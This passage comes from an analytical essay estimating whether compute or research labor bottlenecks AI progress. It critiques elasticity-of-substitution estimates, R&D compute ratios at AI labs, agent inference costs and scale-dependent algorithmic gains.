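When they first posted the work online for comment, they said that for this reason they would pick the frontier-relative version if they had to choose. They admitted that the argument was "far from airtight", because when both models are wrong, an extra control can make the bias larger. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck to an intelligence explosion, but they didn't change their minds by a huge amount and rated their overall confidence as medium. The paper keeps the argument for the frontier-relative version but drops the preference. It notes that the total-compute version has relatively better data and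 says that it isn't obvious which specification is correct.

The fixed ratio weakens the argument further. Under the one-third rule, ln(K_res/L) equals ln K_tra minus ln L plus a constant, so ln K_tra is part of the dependent variable. Suppose the total-compute measure were correct and σ were 2.58, but the wage and price data contained errors, as they surely do. Training compute and compute per researcher both grew enormously, so a regression that includes both ln K_tra and the noisy price ratio would put most of the weight on ln K_tra, and the coefficient on prices would shrink toward zero. Adding ln K_tra would then change the estimate of σ even though the total-compute measure was correct.

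For the same reason, the better fit of the frontier-relative regression isn't evidence in its favor. It explains 98 percent of the variation in compute per researcher, against 86 percent for the total-compute version, but one of its inputs is also a component of the quantity it predicts. Comparing the fits would be a fair test with independent data on research compute, which the paper doesn't have.

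Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu's result for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labor, without mentioning the opposite estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

### Thirty million dollars or a billion

A commenter on the online version pointed out that the compute figures were too low by a factor of more than thirty. The commenter calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method gave OpenAI about 4 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute and 1.3 × 10²⁵ of research compute for 2023 and 2024. That much research compute would have cost around $30 million, but OpenAI was known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024.

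The same commenter wondered what the reported training budget had paid for. The one-third ratio comes from press figures, which Epoch AI gives as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter spread over several years for accounting purposes. Three billion dollars would have paid for about fifty models the size of GPT-4, so much of the "training" money probably went to experiments, and the ratio may not separate experiments from final runs at all.

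Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of this kind need not affect σ. Suppose that true research compute is q times the figure in the dataset. The total-compute equation then becomes

ln(K_res/L) = constant − ln q + σ·ln(w/r)

with K_res still standing for the figure in the dataset. If q is 30 in every year, it only changes the constant. The slope remains correct as long as q is unrelated to relative prices.

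The reply's algebra is right, but its condition is hard to meet. Relative prices moved mostly in one direction over the decade, so any other variable with a trend is correlated with them, and q could easily have had a trend. If a laboratory published most of the models it trained in 2016 but kept most of them private in 2024, a public list of models would miss far more of its compute in the later year. If q rose tenfold while wages rose a hundredfold relative to the price of compute, the regression would understate σ by 0.5, and the total-compute estimate should be about 3.1. The frontier-relative estimate would also be wrong, by an amount that depends on how q moved with prices when training compute is held fixed. The commenter's figures show a large error in 2023 and 2024, but to correct σ we would also need to know the size of the error in earlier years.

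### Letting better algorithms cheapen compute

In another exchange, a commenter pointed out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that their total-compute estimate had ignored this. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, A, doubled every eight months, added it to the price term, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's check with adjusted compute prices gives the same estimate and standard error, so it is presumably the same calculation.

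Taken at face value, this removes the evidence for substitutes. A σ of 0.89 is about one standard error below 1, which suggests an elasticity close to 1 or slightly below it. But the equation they gave for the calculation appears to leave something out. It was

ln(K_res/L) = constant + σ·ln(w·A/r)

If a laboratory minimizes its costs and its research effort is F(A·K_res, L), the same derivation as in the previous section gives

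ln(A·K_res/L) = constant + σ·ln(w·A/r)

The first equation accounts for the fall in the price of useful compute but not for the increase in useful compute per researcher. It therefore compares the same growth in compute per researcher with a much larger fall in price, and underestimates how strongly laboratories responded to the price.

A rough correction is possible using the published numbers. Let p be the yearly growth of ln(w/r) and k the yearly growth of ln(K_res/L), and assume that both grew steadily. A doubling every eight months means that ln A grows by about 1.04 a year. The main estimate tells us that k/p is 2.58, and the adjusted one that k/(p + 1.04) is 0.89. Solving these gives a p of about 0.55 and a k of about 1.42. With A on both sides, the estimate becomes

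σ = (1.42 + 1.04) / (0.55 + 1.04) ≈ 1.5

So labor and compute are substitutes again, though less strongly than in the main estimate. If trends are steady, the corrected figure cannot fall below 1 at any rate of algorithmic progress, because compute per researcher grew faster than relative prices, and adding the same amount to both growth rates brings their ratio closer to 1 without crossing it. If A had already been on both sides of Whitfill and Wu's regression, a result of 0.89 would require compute to have become more expensive relative to wages, but it became cheaper.

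The correction depends on how much algorithmic progress helps experiments. Another participant in the discussion doubted that experiments had gained as much as AI labor, since experiments are mostly training and AI labor is mostly inference. If experiments benefited at half the assumed rate, σ would be about 1.8. A σ between 1.5 and 2.6 is therefore a reasonable estimate from the total-compute evidence, provided that research compute grew in step with training compute.

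Better algorithms still cancel out of the frontier-relative measure, except in one case raised in the discussion. If a laboratory stopped making its models more capable and instead used better algorithms to train them with less and less compute, it could run more experiments at the size of its largest run. Laboratories weren't doing this between 2014 and 2024, so the exception matters more for forecasts than for these estimates.

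### Are laboratories buying the cheapest mix?

All of the estimates assume that laboratories choose the cheapest combination of researchers and compute. One commenter tested this against a guess that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5 and doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. One percent more researchers would then raise output about 2.5 times as much as one percent more chips, so at the cheapest mix, payroll should be about 2.5 times the research compute bill. The commenter put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and thought it more likely that an assumption was wrong than that the elasticity was as extreme as 2.58 or −0.10.

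The reply cited reports that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a salary-to-compute ratio of 0.7. That reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of a laboratory's research spending, which would put the ratio between about 0.3 and 0.7.

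The size of the gap depends on a guess about what researchers are worth, so it doesn't refute the model. But there are good reasons to think that the prices in the data differ from the prices laboratories face. The reply conceded two, the cost of hiring very quickly and bulk discounts on compute, and accepted that both may have changed over time. If good researchers became harder to find at the going wage, the true cost of labor rose faster than the wage data show. Laboratories would have been responding to a bigger change in relative prices than the one in the regression, and the total-compute estimate would be too high.

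### A small sample with a common trend

Twenty-seven firm-years would be a small sample even if they were independent, and nearly all the variables trend in one direction, so there are few separate changes to learn from. With only four clusters, clustered standard errors are also usually too small. The direction of causation is uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu point out that if AI researchers became more productive for some other reason, both their wages and the compute each of them used could rise, without one causing the other. To address this, they used an instrument, a variable that should affect a laboratory's mix of inputs only through the wages it pays. Their instrument was the general level of skilled wages in each laboratory's area, and it gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. The F-statistic, the usual test of an instrument's strength, should exceed about 10, but it is 125 for the total-compute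 regression and only 9.9 for the frontier-relative one. Local wages are also a doubtful choice in San Francisco, where an AI boom can raise them directly.

### An estimate from research results

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* also estimated σ, but from research results rather than spending. It used 136 computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021, and related each model's improvement over earlier ones to its training compute and its authors' skill, which a neural network estimated from their publication records. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, and are slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

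This method doesn't assume that researchers chose the cheapest mix, and it doesn't need wages or chip prices. But its formula is an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1, so it is less reliable for values as far from 1 as 2.58 or zero. It also counts only the compute that trained the published model, leaving out the failed and preliminary experiments behind it. This compute is neither a laboratory's total research compute nor the ratio of that total to its largest run, so we can't use the result to determine which of the two measures is right.

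## Measuring the ratio and checking both measures against history

Both panel estimates assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. Outsiders still have no yearly data to replace that assumption. But Denain and Wu estimated how three companies divided their R&D compute spending over about a year each, and final training runs accounted for well under half of it at all three.

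### What the final runs cost

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column is calculated from the shares. If we count everything except final runs as research compute, the ratio at OpenAI was about nine to one, or 28 times the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not affect their estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. So we need to know how reliable these figures are and whether the ratio has changed.

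The R&D spending comes from company accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's figures come from documents it shared with investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the final quarter. Companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

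They had to estimate the cost of the final runs themselves, in most cases from the number of operations each model took to train:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For ordinary training at the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ operations could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of values and applied the same utilization and price to every model within each draw, so errors in these two assumptions don't average out across models.

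Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At the lower range, this part of training would be about three times as expensive.

They say the error bars on all three shares are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes what MiniMax spent developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its reported spending covers rented computing but not the machines it owns.

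Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost of that run from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the same range of prices. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, an 80 percent interval is about $200 million to $750 million, or 4 to 15 percent of the R&D total.

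That total is uncertain too. OpenAI's accounts listed $1 billion of research compute as "amortized" over several years, so OpenAI charged only part of the cost to 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and therefore doubled the figure. Under that assumption, the ratio of other R&D to final runs is about 9. It would be 7 if the $1 billion was the whole cost, or 14 if OpenAI spread the cost over four years.

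### How definitions move the ratio

Even a forecaster with perfect accounts would have to choose among several ratios. The estimates below are all for OpenAI in 2024, and the last three are rough calculations from Epoch AI's figures.

| Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as the panel assumed it | Training compute | 0.33 |
| R&D spending outside final runs | All final runs | 9.4 |
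| R&D spending outside final runs | GPT-4.5's final run | 11.5 |
| R&D spending outside final runs | GPT-4o's final run | about 100 |
| R&D chip-hours outside final runs | GPT-4.5's chip-hours | about 6 |
| R&D operations outside final runs | GPT-4.5's operations | about 3 |

Dividing by the largest run instead of all the year's final runs changes the ratio little here, because GPT-4.5 accounts for about four fifths of the final-run spending. At a laboratory that trained five equally large models in a year, the same choice would make the ratio five times as large.

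The date assigned to a run can matter much more. GPT-4.5's main training run probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI released the model in early 2025. A dataset that dates models by release would therefore compare OpenAI's 2024 spending with GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o took perhaps a ninth of GPT-4.5's compute, the ratio would jump to about a hundred.

To convert dollars into chip-hours, we need to know how many chips OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity as the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. With steady growth in between, OpenAI had about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. If R&D took the same share of chip-hours as of spending, about three quarters, then GPT-4.5 used 13 percent of the R&D chip-hours but only 8 percent of the R&D dollars. The shares differ because OpenAI's total bill works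 out at about $3.60 per chip-hour, while Epoch AI priced the final run at about $2.

The last row also allows for idle time between experiments and after failed jobs. It assumes that chips do half as much useful work per hour in experiments as in a final run, which is a guess.

The ratio based on operations and a single run comes closest to the definition of the frontier-relative measure, but it also involves the most guesswork. It is still about nine times as high as the panel assumed.

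### The year the largest run shrank

The ratio stays constant only if research compute and the largest training run grow at the same rate, but at OpenAI in 2025 they moved in opposite directions. R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, while GPT-5, released that August, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

The growth was larger when measured in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity reached the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that R&D used roughly half of it over the year. R&D chip-hours, estimated by the same method as before, nearly tripled while spending rose 1.8-fold. If GPT-4.5 remained OpenAI's largest run, the ratio in chip-hours rose from about 6 to about 20. The ratio rose further with GPT-5 as the denominator.

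Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to a change in methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. New techniques for training models to reason then made scaling up post-training at least as useful as scaling up pre-training by the same proportion. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one that had needed $200 million of pre-training.

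OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because that would have taken too much time or experimental compute. Post-training involves running the model many times in practice environments, so each test takes more compute when the model is larger. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, but if it is right, this supports a frontier exponent (δ) above zero for this kind of research.

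It is also a problem for the frontier-relative regression, which takes the size of the largest run as given. If OpenAI kept GPT-5 small partly because experiments on a larger model cost too much, then the price of experiments affected the size of the run, and the estimate of σ would be biased even with perfect data on research compute.

A better panel needs years like 2025, when the largest training run stopped growing while chips kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so the ratio may have fallen again since then.

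Across the industry, the trend in this ratio depends on which models count as the frontier. Epoch AI reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, but that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest models were often not the best ones. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. The ratio of its total compute to its largest run would have fallen by about a third if that run grew fivefold a year, but risen almost sixfold if the run grew only threefold over the full two years.

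Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that sum covers inference as well as R&D. Google DeepMind supplies the most years in Whitfill and Wu's panel, but even its total compute is unclear. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because it is hard to tell how much of Google's hardware the laboratory uses. Denain and Wu found stock-market filings the best source and hoped for more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, is an obvious place to look for data on a fourth company.

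### Agents on the research chips

The numerator of the ratio has also become harder to define. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, states that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which runs AI agents as they write and debug researchers' code, grew 100-fold in six months.

The announcement doesn't give a starting level. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have ended anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 100 percent. Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents, counted in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work and each token took the same compute, total research compute would have had to shrink by more than three quarters. That is very unlikely, so either each token took more compute or the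 two figures cover different uses.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. For illustration, if 2,000 people averaged $2,000 a day each over 250 working days, the total would be $1 billion, or about 4 percent of R&D compute spending if R&D takes half of OpenAI's $50 billion.

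That correction would be small, but it may grow. Emberson estimates the recent growth of this usage at customer prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Five more doublings would take the illustrative bill from 4 percent of the R&D budget to more than 100 percent, so growth must slow, the price per token must fall, or experiments must use fewer chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day by November.

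In Whitfill and Wu's production function, the compute that runs agents produces labor. If a laboratory has 100 units of "research compute" and its agents' share rises from 0.2 to 20 units, the compute left for experiments falls from 99.8 units to 80. The laboratory has much more labor, but the reported total hasn't changed. An analyst who used that total as K_res would overstate the compute available for experiments by a quarter, under either measure. Cunningham and colleagues add that extra inference for agents loses value if it outgrows the human labor it still depends on, so the laboratory may have gained less research effort than the increase in agent compute suggests.

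Sorting compute by its purpose makes more sense than separating inference from training, because inference can be part of an experiment, as when a model generates thousands of attempted answers during a reinforcement-learning trial. We can count a job as an experiment if it produces evidence about whether a change works, and as labor if it does work that a researcher would otherwise do. Some jobs fit neither description, such as a large model writing synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether that compute belongs to the smaller model's training run.

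OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since its records began in January 2025. This could be because agents set up experiments faster, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The count also doesn't include the size of the experiments, which the frontier-relative measure depends on.

### Compute grew much faster than labor

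We don't have a time series for the ratio, but we can still check whether either measure fits the broad history of the field. Compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million) in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current boom. AI research labor grew by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude. These rough figures come from one reader's reply to Davidson's Forethought note, but the gap is so wide that small errors don't matter.

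The reader argued that researchers and chips are unlikely to be complements given such a gap. When one complement outgrows the other ten-thousandfold, the scarce one limits progress, which would imply one of two things here, neither of which seems true. If adding either input is valuable today, chips must have been so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Alternatively, if the two were balanced in 2012, extra chips should be almost worthless now.

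The same argument applies to budgets. Compute's share of spending reflects the value of a little more compute, so we can use the reader's figures to predict spending. In the table, we assume that labor and compute each take half of research spending today, that labor has grown by three and a half orders of magnitude since 2012, and that the weight γ has stayed the same. For the frontier-relative measure, we also assume that laboratories can run as many frontier-sized experiments now as they could in 2012.

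| σ | Compute's share in 2012, total-compute measure | Compute's share in 2012, frontier-relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.83 | 89% | 17% |
| 0.91 | 74% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 94% |
| 2.58 | 0.2% | 99% |

Compute's share of spending was surely well below half in 2012, when a university group could set records with a couple of consumer graphics cards. Whitfill and Wu's data, which start in 2014, also show labor's share falling over time. This trend rules out complements under the total-compute measure and substitutes under the frontier-relative one. We can't use it to tell which of the two remaining combinations is right, for the same reason that we couldn't use the panel.

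Davidson found the argument persuasive against the simple model. He concluded that anyone who measures compute as the total should use a ρ above −0.2 (a σ above 0.83). Based on the table, that bound still seems too low, since even a σ of 0.91 implies that compute made up three quarters of research spending in 2012.

Davidson also conceded that the objection is weaker against the frontier-relative measure. The number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude, and he guessed that it had shrunk slightly over the past decade. He estimated that labor grew about a hundredfold over that decade, or about tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and for weaker recruits as the field expanded. With a σ of 0.71 and a steady number of experiments, tenfold growth in labor would raise compute's share from 28 percent to 50 percent. Compute would have become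 more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers would still be useful, which he thought roughly realistic.

A skeptic who prefers total compute could instead blame the CES function. Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate the function over many orders of magnitude when forecasting an intelligence explosion, and the table makes the same kind of extrapolation into the past. The reader suggested a model in which more compute always speeds up research, and labor multiplies that speed, but only up to a limit that hardly depends on the amount of compute. The supply of chips could then grow faster than the number of researchers for decades without chips becoming worthless, while a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would still hit the limit. The history of budgets and growth rates can't rule out this model, because the limit would be above any amount of labor that labs have used so far.

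### Did frontier-sized experiments run short?

Davidson uses worldwide historical trends as evidence against the frontier-relative measure. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If those experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

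Another reader replied that individual laboratories may not have experienced such a shortage. If OpenAI once spent $1 million on training a model and now spends $100 million, it could still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full training run, using half as much compute as that run. The reader acknowledged that the whole field might be running fewer such experiments, and that laboratories now share fewer of their results.

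Davidson had the impression, though he said he wasn't confident, that laboratories had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute. He guessed that OpenAI's largest runs took far less than a tenth of its compute around 2015, and that this was no longer true by 2025. Epoch AI's figures only partly support this. GPT-4.5 took about 6 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, or about 10 percent of its chip-hours, but a run of the same size would have taken only about 2 percent of its chip-hours in 2025. The ratio may have fallen for most of the decade, but at OpenAI it then rose sharply.

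Even a real shortage of frontier-sized experiments need not have slowed progress. Davidson estimates that labor grew a hundredfold in ten years, which is about 25-fold in seven. With that growth, a σ of 0.71 and equal shares today, research effort grew about eightfold over the seven years if the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, and about sixfold if the number fell to a fifth of its starting level. The shortage makes little difference because, in this model, labor was the scarcer input at the start, and labor is what grew. Davidson's argument would be much stronger if experiments had been the tighter constraint throughout.

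This defense of the frontier-relative measure implies high returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by Cunningham and colleagues' simple measure. If effort rose only eightfold, r was about three, and if effort rose sixfold, about three and a half. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with intervals that reach 3.2. The frontier-relative measure is therefore compatible with steady progress only if ideas have become harder to find more slowly than most estimates suggest. Alternatively, researchers may have learned to extrapolate from experiments that were smaller relative to the largest training run, in which case the total-compute measure would be closer to the truth.

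OpenAI provided a small example in August 2026 of what a laboratory does when it can't use its newest models. After finding preliminary evidence that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on them to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but a 17.2 percent rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those percentages imply that the other models already had about three times as many chips as Astra, although earlier restrictions had probably reduced Astra's share.

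OpenAI treats this as evidence that compute is flexible and remains valuable when some uses are blocked. That fits the total-compute measure better than a strict version of the frontier-relative one, which predicts that experiments on other models should be poor replacements if those models are smaller. But the figures show only that researchers kept the chips busy for a week, not how much they learned.

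### A laboratory of slow thinkers

The reader who raised the growth-rate objection also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens whose brains work ten times more slowly than ours, and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The reader guessed that this company would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If slower and weaker researchers would slow progress that much, then researchers who think ten times faster than people, and are all as good as the best human researchers, should bring a similar gain, since it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better thinking stopped at the level of OpenAI's current staff.

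Davidson replied, in defense of the frontier-relative measure, that the aliens would have more chips than they could write experiments for, so they would have no use for additional compute. Human researchers constantly ask for more, which shows that our laboratories are not in that position. It might be a coincidence that current researchers are close to the point where experiments become the main limit, but we can observe that they are.

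He didn't find his own answer very plausible. The aliens could surely use extra compute to search automatically through many model designs, or to run every test at full scale. Evolution produced intelligence by trying enormous numbers of variations with almost no thought. He called the alien example probably the strongest argument against the frontier-relative version of the bottleneck, but not a devastating one, because defenders of that version can insist that more compute would be useless to the aliens.

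How much compute the aliens have to insist on depends on σ. Suppose they supply a tenth of the labor of OpenAI's present staff, and that one percent more experiments would raise the present staff's research effort by 0.5 percent. With a σ of 0.71, the same increase would raise the aliens' effort by 0.28 percent, so they would still want more compute, though less urgently. Their research would run at about a quarter of today's pace. Ten times today's labor would raise the pace to about 2.4 times today's, so the benefits of labor diminish gradually and continue past the human level.

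With a σ of 0.5, one percent more experiments would raise the aliens' effort by only 0.09 percent, and with a σ of one third, by 0.01 percent. The thought experiment therefore counts heavily against the panel's frontier-relative estimate of about zero, which implies that extra compute would be useless to the aliens. It counts much less against a σ of 0.7, which is also within that estimate's margin of error.

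## Checking whether useful experiments must be near frontier size

To decide which measure is right, we need to know how the compute required to find and confirm an improvement grows as the largest run grows. The frontier exponent δ expresses this growth, and is 1 under the frontier-relative measure and 0 under the total-compute measure. Budgets and growth rates can't settle the question because they don't show how much researchers learn from an experiment of a given size.

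### Gains that grow with scale

Some innovations save the same share of compute in small and large runs. Others are scale-dependent, meaning the saving changes with the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

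They began by changing one component at a time in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The components were activation functions, positional encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. For each one, they measured how much compute the newer version saved in reaching a fixed loss, the model's error in predicting text. No single change halved the compute needed. Together with the switch to Transformers from an older type of network, the LSTM, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

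They then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million to see how quickly the loss of each falls with compute. Above a floor that no model can beat, loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for a modern Transformer, −0.089 for one without the components introduced after 2017, and −0.067 for an LSTM. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save a roughly constant share of compute. The LSTM falls steadily further behind. If it uses K operations, a Transformer can match it with K/f(K), where

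f(K) ∝ K^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ K^0.28

The Transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 study had favored larger models, but a 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow together. Putting different budgets into Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives an efficiency gain of 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²², and 46 at 10²⁵. A gain of 1.0 means no improvement, so a direct comparison of the two rules at 10¹⁹ operations would have shown no difference.

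The gains multiply to a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023 budgets, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total may be only a factor of about 20.

The largest experiments are about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs to which their results are extrapolated. Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation heroic because the degree of scale-dependence could change with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

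Their figures may also understate scale-dependence, because they count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

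### When small runs show nothing

A gain that grows with scale can still be visible in a tiny experiment, so these results do not necessarily support a δ of 1. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about eightfold even in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, which used less than a hundred-millionth of the compute of a 2025 frontier model. Researchers comparing the two at that size would have correctly chosen the Transformer without knowing that its advantage would reach several hundredfold at larger scales.

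Large experiments become necessary when an idea shows no gain at all in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. The conventional model of AI progress is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They suggest comparing it with

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a laboratory needs more training compute before it can benefit from them.

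| Training compute T | Algorithms A | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, improving the algorithms a hundredfold with compute fixed at 10 leaves capability unchanged. Raising compute tenfold then multiplies capability by a hundred, because the larger run can use more of what researchers already knew. Estimating algorithmic efficiency as C divided by T would therefore show a tenfold improvement between the last two rows, even though researchers discovered nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic example of this mistake. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more and more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

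Suppose researchers want to know whether a new algorithm with an A of 200 is better than their current one with an A of 100. By the same formula, both give a capability of 50 · 50 = 2,500 in a test run of 50 units. In a run of 150 units, the old algorithm gives 15,000 and the new one 22,500. Their capabilities differ only in runs of more than 100 units. If the laboratory's largest run is also 100 units, every useful test has to be at least that big. So δ is 1, and the extrapolation factor x, the number of useful tests that fit into the compute of the largest run, is at most 1.

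Cunningham and colleagues offer two readings of the historical pattern. Better algorithms may inherently need more compute before they help. In that case, automated research on fixed hardware would soon stop producing more capable models, however many good ideas it generated. Alternatively, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would help only at far larger scales, and couldn't have tested them. A laboratory that expected its compute to stay fixed might instead look for ways to get more out of runs of the size it had.

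DeepSeek's experience gives the second reading some support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that US export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips, and that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million on faster chips. Scarcity does seem to have pushed DeepSeek toward methods that save compute, but Josephson notes that the methods that helped it most work best at large scale, so the company still depended on scale.

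If the second reading is right, a δ estimated from years of rapid growth would be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because it would partly reflect what researchers chose to work on.

### How far small runs predict large ones

Laboratories routinely predict the results of large training runs from small ones. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the relationship between scale and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it could break down at scales beyond those tried so far.

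Those forecasts predicted how well a known recipe would do with more compute, which is fairly easy. Researchers choosing between recipes need forecasts accurate enough to show a modest difference. Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Josephson, said that AI companies regularly find small improvements, sometimes find medium ones, and occasionally find very large ones, which multiply effective compute by about 1.2, 2 and 10 respectively. Starting from a loss of 2.5, and using Gundlach and colleagues' floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.093, these improvements would lower the loss by about 0.4, 1.5 and 4.6 percent.

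The best recent forecasts are accurate enough to detect a medium improvement, but could miss a small one. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on data mixtures not used to fit its formula, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. A medium improvement would be larger than even the maximum error. In practice, researchers forecast both recipes in the same way, so some of the error cancels when they compare the two.

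Predicting what a model can do is harder than predicting its loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark scores to within three percentage points on average, but only for runs up to 6.7 times larger than the ones it used. So x depends on what researchers want to predict, and could be 10,000 for the loss of a familiar recipe but less than 10 for a benchmark score.

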